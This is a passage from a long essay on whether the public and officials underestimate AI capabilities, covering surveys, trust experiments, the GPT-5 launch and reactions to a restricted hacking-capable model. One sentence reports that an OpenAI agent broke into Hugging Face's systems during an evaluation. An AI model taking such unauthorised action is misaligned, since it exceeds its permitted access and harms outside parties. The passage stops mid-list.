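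Microsoft's other results weaken the objection about the physicians. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The gap was smaller, at 33 percentage points instead of 47, but still wide.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the lead is large enough that some of the 38% who rated AI as worse than professionals are probably wrong about the central skill of working out what a patient has from the findings. How many depends on what they took "diagnosing medical conditions" to mean. They could also be right about the AI they can use. A question about a named system and a written set of cases could distinguish these possibilities, which YouGov's question can't.

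### Beliefs and results in software

The public seems to judge AI more accurately on software. In YouGov's survey, 54% of people thought AI was at least as good as professionals at creating software, and 24% thought it was worse. Excluding those who weren't sure, about seven in ten thought AI was at least as good.

METR's rough estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, supports a high opinion of AI's programming ability. But a model is expected to succeed only half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, which is not enough for most employers, and METR's tasks come with clear instructions. Even the stronger models that Hong later tested fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

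"About equal" is therefore a reasonable summary of where AI stood, though people could defend "better" or "worse" depending on the task they had in mind. A respondent who imagined writing a short, well-specified program might say that AI was faster and just as good, while one who imagined running a software project for a year might say that it was worse. It would be unfair to count the 24% as mistaken, and there is no sign that most Americans were unaware that AI can program.

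### Awareness of mistakes

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people chosen to match the US population. Of these, 70% said that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. People who say that AI makes mistakes can seem to have a low opinion of it.

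The 70% who said models make mistakes "at least sometimes" were right, since every current model does. But that answer fits a model that is wrong once in 200 answers as well as one that is wrong half the time. It is impossible to tell whether people underestimate a model without knowing how often they expect it to be wrong.

After allowing for attitudes and use, Kelley and colleagues found that people who were very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes, and 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results, compared with people who were unfamiliar with it. Experienced users can consistently hold both views because they have seen it do a lot of good work and have also caught its mistakes.

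Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to testing what people know. They surveyed 2,519 US adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025 and asked whether they agreed with statements about AI's errors. Several of the statements are plainly true or false, so answers to them can be marked right or wrong.

| Statement | Answer | Right | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Wrong |
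|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definitive answer from AI might still be wrong | True | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| AI connected to the internet never makes things up | False | 68% | 24% | 9% |
| AI may answer a factual question wrongly | True | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI always tells the truth | False | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way | False | 49% | 36% | 15% |

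The public did well on these statements, and many of those who didn't answer correctly chose the neutral option. 53% of respondents said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. But every wrong answer in the table overestimates AI, so the statements can be used to identify people who trust AI blindly but not people who underestimate it. Someone who believed that a chatbot is wrong nine times out of ten, for example, would get full marks.

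Respondents could overestimate or underestimate AI on other statements in the survey, but those statements don't have clear right answers. For example, 49% agreed that generative AI systems are "capable of producing reliable content", and 26% disagreed. In a YouGov survey six months later, 47% said they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information. Whether these figures are too low depends on how often a source must be right to count as reliable, and on what people ask the AI.

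In a survey by Eom and colleagues, 26% of people agreed that generative AI can distinguish what is true from what is false, while 48% disagreed. Experiments show that models can partly do this, so a simple "no" underestimates them. Even the old models tested by Steyvers and colleagues had internal probabilities that separated right answers from wrong ones to some degree.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes also may not prevent the misplaced trust that the same experiments found. A person can know that chatbots make things up and still believe a confidently worded answer.

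### What the surveys leave out

Some recent surveys of public opinion on AI provide little evidence of how capable people think it is, because their questions cover other topics. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of a US survey, with 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Respondents said what impact they expected AI to have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. For medical research and discoveries, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. For jobs, 12% expected a positive impact and 58% a negative one.

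An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey compared people by how much they had used AI in the past month. Among frequent users, 72% expected a positive impact on medical research, compared with 31% of people who had not used it. Part of this gap comes from people with no opinion rather than a low one, since 23% of non-users were unsure, compared with 5% of frequent users. The survey did not ask what AI can do now, so it does not directly show whether non-users underrate current models.

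*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported a Pew survey from February 2026 that asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, in general or by brand, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Agents were not among the types of answer given by at least 3% of people. About half of the adults did not use chatbots. When a poll asks about "AI", many people are therefore giving their opinion of chatbots, sometimes second-hand, and a low rating may be a fair judgement of the system they had in mind.

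All these surveys are American. Anthropic also collected answers to a shortened set of its questions from 23,075 people in 146 countries, but they were visitors to its website who chose to take a quiz, so they aren't a representative sample of any country's public.

The evidence that the public underestimates AI is strongest for medical diagnosis, although the size of the error is unknown. On Anthropic's eight tasks taken together, the public rated current AI about as highly as the people who build it did, and its opinion of AI's ability on software was close to the measured results. Most people also know that AI makes mistakes.

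The surveys largely omit the abilities that matter most for access. YouGov's 22 activities include stand-up comedy, therapy and writing novels, but not breaking into a computer network, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. AISI and other testers have measured that ability in detail, but these surveys have no comparable measure of what the public believes about it, so they cannot show whether people underestimate it.

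## Why people judge AI by weaker systems than the best

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote on X of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability", as Axios reported in *The three realities of AI*. He thought that people judge AI by the systems they have used, and that most have used weak ones. If he is right, someone can judge a free chatbot accurately and still badly underestimate the best agents. Surveys about "AI" in general would not reveal this error.

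### Karpathy's argument

Karpathy wrote that many people tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in 2025 and let it shape their opinion of AI too much. They laugh at its mistakes, such as those in viral videos where its voice mode stumbled over whether to drive or walk to a car wash. Those systems don't show what coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can do.

Karpathy added that paying for the best model may not change anyone's mind. A subscriber who spends $200 a month will see little of the recent progress if she uses AI for search, writing and advice, because the largest gains have come in programming, mathematics and research. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the two reasons Karpathy gave for this.

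One reason is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works best when scores are quick to produce and hard to dispute. A program can check whether software passes its tests, but it can't reliably tell which of two condolence letters is better. Companies can have people judge the letters, which is slow, or use other models, which are easier to fool than people.

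The other reason, Karpathy argued, is that skill at technical work is worth more to business customers, so developers assign the largest part of their teams to improving it.

Karpathy was describing his own feed on X, which isn't a representative sample of the public, and he offered no measurements. He is also an extreme user, who told a podcast that he spends 16 hours a day directing AI agents. His reasons are plausible, but they don't imply that the gains are limited to programming. Diagnoses can also be checked, and Microsoft's diagnostic system beat generalist physicians by a wide margin, so people who never write code may be missing more of AI's gains than he suggested.

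### Who uses the strongest models

In February 2026, about 50 million consumers paid for ChatGPT, or about 5.6% of its weekly users. Search Engine Land noted that OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users, which raises the share to about 6.6%.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that by December OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers, or 8.3% of its roughly 1.2 billion weekly users. That is roughly 70% more than in February if business users are counted in both months. The number seems to have doubled from February's 50 million because only the new total includes business plans, as Kowalski (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*.

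American households pay for AI even less often. In *Not quite mAInstream*, Bowley and Wadford (2026) found from payment records that about 3% of Bank of America's customer households paid for an AI service. PNC, another bank, put the figure at about 2% of all US households, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. Household payments leave out the many people whose employer or university pays (Michigan Public, *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?*, 2026). Even so, few people pay compared with the half of US adults who use chatbots (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

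Free users get limited access to newer models. Michigan Public reported that in June 2026, OpenAI let them send its default model ten messages every five hours before switching them to a weaker one. The $20 plan allowed up to 1,280 messages a day. Ten messages are enough to get a recipe, but someone testing how much work a model can do will soon run out.

The divide is sharper for agents. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in the same story that OpenAI would probably always offer a free ChatGPT, but he did not promise a free version of the agent he expected to succeed it. In December, OpenAI released Dots, an always-on agent, to paying users worldwide.

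How people use AI also limits which of its capabilities they see. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that in a June 2025 US Census Bureau survey, searching for information was the most common use, at 35.1% of respondents. A year later, Axios reported that basic search was still the most common use of chatbots. People who use AI mainly for search will probably judge it by how well it searches.

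Even customers of the same company can get very different models. In a 2026 report on how people use Claude, part of its Economic Index series, Anthropic found that Opus, one of its most capable models, handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code but only 10% of those in its chat and Cowork products. Pew Research Center reported in *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) that only 6% of U.S. adults said they ever used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

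This narrow exposure may be widening. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users now use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of work. But a person can go from asking about recipes to asking about taxes and holiday plans without ever seeing an agent work for an hour.

### Old models in new products

People often can't tell which model they are using. When Willison wrote about ChatGPT's voice mode in April 2026, its self-reported knowledge cutoff was April 2024, and he identified it as a GPT-4o-era model. Such self-reports can be wrong, but Karpathy also thought that OpenAI had somewhat neglected voice mode. Willison observed that people naturally expect an AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. Someone who tried voice mode that spring could have believed they were testing the state of the art while using a model about two years behind it.

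In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, to research an ingredient and plan a day out. All had used other AI assistants but not Copilot. They relied on what they already believed about language models and internet search, and none mentioned learning from Microsoft's instructions.

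Seymour and colleagues argue that this carry-over matters because companies put the same few models into many products, under new names and without showing the version. A user who doesn't know that she used an old model can only conclude that AI in general failed. But the participants often blamed themselves when Copilot failed, thinking that a better prompt would have worked. People who do this may excuse a weak model rather than underestimate a strong one. The sample was small, with an average age of 25, so the study shows that both reactions are possible but not how common they are.

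### Early failures

A bad first experience could keep someone's opinion of AI low after the models improve. Seymour and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw a system's weaknesses at the start later underestimated it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites 2015 experiments in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing its forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

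Newer experiments with generative AI find a weaker effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, a person who cares only about her average winnings should bid

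bid = $0.50 × (her estimate of the chance of success)

Dividing the average bids by $0.50 therefore gives a rough idea of what people believed. The last column below shows the results of this calculation, which Anthis and colleagues did not report.

| Errors in ten attempts | Success rate shown | Average bid | Success rate the bid implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
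| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

People who had just watched the tool succeed nine times out of ten bid as if it would work about half the time. They may have underestimated the tool less than their bids suggest, because they had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their own skill. Many people also bid low because they dislike risk.

The change in the bids is easier to interpret than their level. Between the first row and the last, the success rate shown fell by 40 percentage points. That drop was worth 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only about six cents. Ten attempts are a small sample, so it was reasonable not to adjust fully. Still, errors made people slightly more cautious but did not lead them to reject the tool.

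Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on easy diagrams to lower people's opinions of AI more than errors on hard ones, as Dreyfuss and Raux's work suggested. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, easy errors seemed to matter more to people who rarely or never follow news and other content about AI. If that holds up, absurd mistakes like the car-wash one would lower opinions of AI most among people who know the least about it.

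People's own accounts are similarly mixed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their trust had not changed after a language model made something up, 20% reported a small loss of trust, and 31% reported a significant loss. One participant had become a bit suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before.

A failure can lower someone's opinion of an AI only if they notice it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered hard two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and then answered again. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the accurate assistants 67% of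 the time and the inaccurate ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistants persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate ones.

Obvious early failures are therefore a plausible cause of underestimation, while subtle errors are more likely to leave people trusting AI too much. None of these experiments followed people until a better model replaced the one that had failed, so they can't show how long a low opinion lasts.

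### Improvements that only specialists notice

A person can notice an improvement only on tasks the older model got wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model raises the success rate on everyday questions from 97% to 99%. The chance of seeing no mistakes in 20 questions rises from 54% to 82%, so many users of either model will see a perfect record. If the same model raises the success rate on a hard programming task from 10% to 70%, a programmer would notice within an afternoon, because the chance of at least one success in three independent tries rises from 27% to 97%.

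People also need enough knowledge to judge an AI system's work before they can notice how capable it is. Few people can tell whether a proof is correct or how hard it was to find, and a lawyer who sees an agent reorganise a large program cannot tell whether the job would have taken a person an hour or a month. Axios similarly noted that only a tiny fraction of the country could compare the models of July 2026 on a coding test.

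Some tasks are easier to check than others, a point Karpathy emphasised, and this makes the problem worse. Programmers run the code and find out at once whether it works, which is the kind of feedback Jones and colleagues found people need. Someone who asks for career advice may never learn whether it was good. Tasks that are easy to check are easy to train models on and easy for users to grade, so the fastest progress is also the most visible to the people who do that work.

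Expertise doesn't always raise people's opinion of AI. Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Users with at least 15 years of experience gave answers about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. They may have harder jobs, or they may see faults that a beginner would miss. When asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, people most often named work that needs judgement and knowledge of the context.

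### Models the public cannot try

Ordinary users cannot test a restricted model, as Claude Mythos still was in July 2026. They have to rely on what its developer and a few outside testers publish about it.

This could cause underestimation that better habits wouldn't fix. Someone who pays for the best public model, tries it on hard tasks and judges it perfectly will still underestimate the strongest AI systems if she assumes that nothing better than the public model exists.

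But restricting access to a model can also raise expectations. A company that withholds a model because of its abilities publicizes them, and people who can't try the model can't discover its weaknesses either. Which effect is larger depends on how many people hear about the model and whether they believe the company. Surveys of general opinion about AI don't measure either factor.

### What pushes beliefs up

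People also see AI at its best. *Public beliefs about AI behavior anchor to the right tail of performance*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, argues that companies, journalists and users share the results that astonish them, while ordinary failures are too dull to spread. It concludes that people judge AI by its rarest successes and so overestimate how reliable and independent it is. The post contains no measurements of what people believe, and the forum automatically rejected it under its rule against AI-written work. Its reasoning about selection is still sound, because even a model that usually fails will probably succeed at least once in enough tries, and people watching a video of that success can't see the other attempts.

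Social media amplifies the worst AI results along with the best. The car-wash videos, for example, spread because the mistake was funny. Someone's impression of AI may depend on whether her friends share its successes or its mistakes.

A human-like manner raises expectations more consistently. Seymour and colleagues review evidence that people automatically expect human-like interfaces to be better at tasks suited to human intelligence, which fits Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people relied more on a chatty, named AI. Companies can influence these expectations through their product descriptions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), whose first study had 470 participants, examined how such descriptions change beliefs about whether a model can have intentions, remember things or feel tired. Believing that a chatbot gets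 tired is different from believing it can write software, so this is only indirect evidence about perceived capability.

In several experiments, people started with a high opinion of AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reported in 2023 that participants overestimated AI agents' performance relative to their own. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on AI advice in the first conversations and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors. In their fourth experiment, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. These results are evidence against the idea that most people begin by dismissing AI, although people can trust an AI's answer about probability without having any view of what an agent can do.

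### Whether exposure changes beliefs

If people underestimate AI because they have used weak systems, using stronger ones should raise their opinion of it. Users do have a higher opinion of AI than non-users. In Annenberg's survey, frequent users were much more likely than non-users to expect AI to help medical research, though that is a prediction about AI's effects rather than a judgment of its capabilities.

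Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used Claude. People who more often handed it whole tasks, with little input of their own, thought AI could already do a larger share of their work. So did people who used Claude Code for a larger share of their sessions.

Anthropic offers two explanations. People who delegate whole tasks may see for themselves what AI can finish, or people who already believe in AI may be more willing to delegate. A third possibility is that people who delegate more have different jobs from those who delegate less. A translator may delegate more than a site manager because AI can do more of a translator's work, in which case both have judged AI correctly for their own jobs.

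Heavy users differ from other people in many ways before they start using agents. About 30% of the people in Anthropic's sample worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Bowley and Wadford found that households earning more than $125,000 and younger generations made up the largest share of those paying for AI. People who get poor results may also give up, leaving the satisfied ones to become experienced users. This is a reason to be cautious about Axios' report, based on an earlier Anthropic study, that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often.

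A survey that sorts people by how much they say they use AI will also put some of them in the wrong group. Many people encounter AI without knowing it, in search summaries and customer service, and *The efficiency-gain illusion* found that people use it for simple tasks more often than they predict.

To separate learning from prior belief, researchers could give a random half of a group of free users a frontier agent for a month, help them try it on hard tasks, and then ask both halves what AI can do. None of the experiments above did this. Jones et al. and Anthis et al. did randomly vary how well an AI performed, and people relied more on the better one, so what people see does affect what they do. But in Jones et al.'s work, the effect disappeared when nobody told participants which answers were right. A stronger model might therefore change people's minds mainly when they can check its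 work.

The comparison between Anthropic's staff and the public is the main reason to doubt that exposure matters very much. The staff have used some of the strongest AI systems, yet they rated current AI much as the public did and differed mostly about the future. By contrast, people who used Claude in different ways disagreed about what AI can do now but expected similar progress over the next 12 months. These results may conflict because the groups were asked about different things. The staff and the public judged the same eight tasks, some of them so easy or so hard that experience hardly matters, while the Claude users judged their own jobs. Exposure probably matters most for tasks between those extremes, such as a day's programming, which few people outside technical work have seen an AI agent attempt.

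## What lawmakers and officials believe about current models

Lawmakers and officials can restrict a model or leave it open, so their mistakes about AI could matter more than voters' mistakes, but much less is known about what officials and lawmakers believe. Most surveys of officials ask how they use AI, what they fear from it or how they would regulate it. One survey asked what AI agents can do now, but only about 40 people, most of them cybersecurity experts, answered that part.

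### What the surveys asked

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked local elected officials how they expected AI to affect their communities and the country between 2025 and 2050. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked state legislators what they knew about AI, whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and how they would regulate it. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) and Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* report on a survey that covered federal policymakers' own use of AI. A poll in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) covered AI use and regulation.

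The exception is a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Who answered | When | Replies | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state legislators' offices | Late 2021 to early 2022 | 129 of 7,355 emailed (about 2%) | Knowledge of AI, opinions of it, regulation |
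| US local elected officials | 2022 and 2023 | 524, then 504 | Future effects, regulation |
| US federal policymakers and senior staff | February to April 2026 | 2,060 | Their own use of AI |
| Ohio legislators | March 2026 | 40 of 132 | Their own use of AI, regulation |
| US national security practitioners | April to July 2026 | 111 of 350 invited (32%) | Risks, forecasts and policy; for some, present ability |

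The first two surveys are too old to show what anyone thinks of current models. The state legislators answered before ChatGPT existed. Only 2% of those surveyed responded, and they may well have been unusually interested in AI.

Many officials say they don't know enough about AI. Among the local officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it, while 30% felt adequately informed. In a June 2023 YouGov poll of British MPs, only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). But people who feel uninformed can overestimate AI's capabilities as easily as they can underestimate them.

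Another YouGov poll asked more than 100 MPs what they trusted AI to do. That is closer to a question about ability, though an MP might not trust AI with a task for reasons of fairness or accountability. Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, which for some may have been because the content is good enough to fool people.

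There is even less evidence from the European Union. The *Forty-Fifth Bi-annual Report* of COSAC, the body that brings together the EU's parliaments, covers the AI tools that parliaments use but is not a survey of what their members think AI can do.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 forum post, used one AI model to research public statements by every member of the US Congress and another to score them. Roughly 20 members seemed to take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The review found no substantial quotes from 151 others. The post calls the scores noisy, and a member who says nothing about AGI may still have an accurate view of today's models.

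### What security specialists think AI agents can do

In the IST survey, 42 respondents chose to answer the cybersecurity section. Of those who answered its question on current AI agents, 95% thought agents could help experts with analysis, 92% thought they could find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% thought they could match human experts on specific tasks.

These specialists don't seem to underestimate AI. They answered the survey after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and later test results support a high opinion of such models' hacking skills. Without a comparable survey of the public, nobody can say whether voters' beliefs are less accurate.

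The sample is a poor guide to officials in general, though. Of the 111 respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, but IST found them through professional networks and warns that people who consider AI important may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey. It has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

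Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe near-universal agreement in respondents' written answers that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." However, the question asked for the biggest gap in the community's understanding of AI, so it invited criticism. Underestimating the pace of progress is also different from underestimating what models can do today.

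One respondent instead thought that leaders overestimate AI's current and near-term capabilities and underestimate how hard it is to build AI into military equipment. Some called current models highly unreliable, and one argued that nobody should use AI for national security or intelligence decisions.

### Where officials get their picture of AI

Six in ten of the federal policymakers in Penta's survey said they used AI at least once a day. They were most likely to use it for background research (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%). These are much the same uses that give the public a narrow view of AI, since editing a memo with a chatbot won't show a senator's aide whether an AI agent can hack into a bank.

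In the same survey, 27% of policymakers said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Daily use of AI was more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%), and 13% of Democrats did not use it in their daily work, compared with 5% of Republicans. If using AI affects how people judge it, the two parties could come to judge the same models differently.

FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which prepares research for members of Congress, tested AI on summarising bills and found that less than 3% of the summaries met its standards. The service's director said that $1.6 million would help it hire AI staff and obtain a specialised model. The poor results may therefore have a lot to do with the tools and how staff used them, but a member who hears only the 3% figure could easily conclude that AI can't summarise a bill.

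In Britain, the Labour MP Mark Sewards launched an AI version of himself to answer constituents' questions. He had to add safeguards after journalists got it to produce unusual responses, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*.

Officials depend heavily on the companies that make the strongest models. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* notes that members of Congress and their staff are rarely at the cutting edge of technology and write laws with less help from civil servants than parliaments get. Respondents to the IST survey worried that this dependence gives companies too much influence over policy. One complained that AI companies "keep saying 'everything is possible'" while their models fail badly in national security work. Such sales talk would lead officials to overestimate AI rather than underestimate it.

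Government testing bodies can check companies' claims. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the British government in December 2025, said AISI's role was to build an evidence base. The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The United States has CAISI, but many IST respondents thought the government lacked the means to test AI systems independently before using them for national security.

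Officials can also take courses on AI, such as the three-day course Stanford HAI held for congressional staff in August 2026 (*Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Interactive demonstrations are meant to teach the same lesson faster. The American non-profit CivAI builds software that shows state and local officials how AI can produce deepfakes or fraudulent emails. With a good demonstration, officials don't have to learn to prompt a model well to see what it can do, which should reduce underestimation. But the makers choose examples that work, so officials can also come away thinking that AI succeeds more often than it does. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of officials' beliefs before and after a demonstration.

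The best evidence that seeing AI changes officials' views comes from the two surveys of local officials, conducted before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes for these changes, and they did not ask officials what ChatGPT could do. The officials may have revised their opinion of AI's abilities, or they may just have started to think about AI.

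ChatGPT seems to have had less effect on what the European Parliament wrote. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, which found that the accounts of AI in the Parliament's documents stayed largely the same from 2020 to 2024. However, official documents follow a legislature's business and may change more slowly than its members' views.

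*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that many respondents to its 2026 survey said they had needed to update their own predictions in recent months. Mauro (2026) notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that IST opened the survey just after the announcement of Claude Mythos. Mythos is therefore a plausible cause, but the timing doesn't show which respondents changed their predictions because of it.

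### GPT-5 and David Sacks

The usual example of officials underestimating AI is their reaction to GPT-5. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, many people expected a leap like those of earlier numbered versions, but the improvement was modest. At launch, the router that decides which of OpenAI's models answers a question was broken, usage limits were tight, and many users disliked the new model's colder manner. OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

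David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X on 9 August (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025) that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (full post in Marginal Revolution, *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He said they had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, whereas the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He also called apocalyptic predictions of job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

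Sacks saw "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" and warned that "this could change" because the race was so dynamic. Most of his post is about where AI was heading and who would control it.

Sacks's main claim about current models was that they needed a lot of prompting and that people had to check their output. That was fair in August 2025, when METR published research showing that agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that people had to fix before they could use it. This makes it hard to show that he underestimated GPT-5 itself.

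Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that nobody should have expected a leap from GPT-5, because it was not a much bigger model than its predecessors, and that its time horizon fell exactly on METR's existing exponential trend. But the popular story had become that AI was reaching its limits, and Transformer expected policymakers to believe it and feel less urgency about preparing for more powerful AI. It suggested that the worst result might be "people like Sacks having a false sense of security".

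Altman told Congress in 2023 that releasing stronger models step by step gives institutions time to adjust. Transformer agreed that this had mostly worked, so it thought a badly named model could do damage. If officials learn about progress from product launches, they draw the wrong conclusion from a disappointing launch even when the measurements haven't changed.

Later models scored well above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Eight months after Sacks's post, Anthropic was withholding a model because of its hacking ability. In July 2026, during an evaluation, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

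Parts of Sacks's post remain accurate. Several American companies still compete at the frontier, and open-weight models are as important as he expected. The least accurate part now is his description of models that need constant prompting and checking, since agents can finish jobs that would take a skilled person more than a day.

### Whether the GPT-5 launch changed policy

No policy can be traced to the launch. Transformer predicted that the launch would affect policymakers but did not name a decision that had changed because of it. The Trump administration had already chosen light regulation, issuing an executive order on removing barriers to AI in January 2025 and an AI Action Plan that July.

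The best candidate among later policies is the attempt to override state AI laws. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, describes a presidential order from December 2025 and a White House framework from March 2026 that both sought to do this. But Dean Ball, who left the White House around the time GPT-5 launched, said the president had already called for such a framework before the launch, when he announced the Action Plan.

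A judgement about GPT-5 is unlikely to explain Donald Trump's agreement to let Nvidia and AMD export AI chips to China in return for 15% of the sales. The agreement became news within days of GPT-5's launch, but the White House's technology staff reportedly did not vet the proposal.

The GPT-5 launch could still have discouraged officials from proposing stricter rules, an effect that would leave no record. It may also have given Sacks a new argument for an opinion he already held. According to Fortune (2026), he was still attacking pessimism about AI in January 2026, five months after the disappointment over GPT-5.

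### Alarm after Claude Mythos

In spring 2026, some officials grew more worried about AI. On 16 April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Rep. Dave Min's website, reports that many members were openly worried by what Anthropic had said about the model's hacking ability. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place.

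Neither Crane nor Frost was among the roughly 20 members the January review listed as taking AGI seriously. That is weak evidence that they changed their minds, because the review was noisy and some members had said little in public. Some in Congress were also already concerned. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Raja Krishnamoorthi argued at an earlier hearing on China that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until it was known to be safe.

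Members raised many other worries at the roundtable, including fake pornography and AI's energy use. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told them he didn't think AI would kill us, though he wanted the government to fund safety research.

The lawmakers had not used Mythos, and most could not have. They relied on a company's description of its own product, much as people had judged progress the previous August by a poor product launch. This time the impression was closer to the test results, but officials who depend on announcements will be misinformed whenever the announcements are inaccurate.

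Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on 1 May that the White House had come to see Anthropic, a company it had been fighting, as both a risk and a necessity. Within weeks, the White House was using export controls against another of the company's models.

On 19 May, the main groups in the European Parliament warned of the risks of relying on foreign companies for models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. They would have had little reason to worry about losing access to these models if they thought the models were weak.

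Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 British lawmakers had backed a campaign by the group ControlAI to have superintelligence recognised as a threat to national and global security. Their support shows that they take future AI seriously, but a lawmaker could back the campaign and still think today's chatbots are mediocre.

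## Whether beliefs about capability change support for restrictions

If the public underestimates AI, this matters to the debate over access only if it affects the rules. The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People think current models are less capable than they are.
2. People who think less of the models see less danger in letting everyone use them, so they are less willing to restrict access.
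3. Lawmakers respond to such beliefs.
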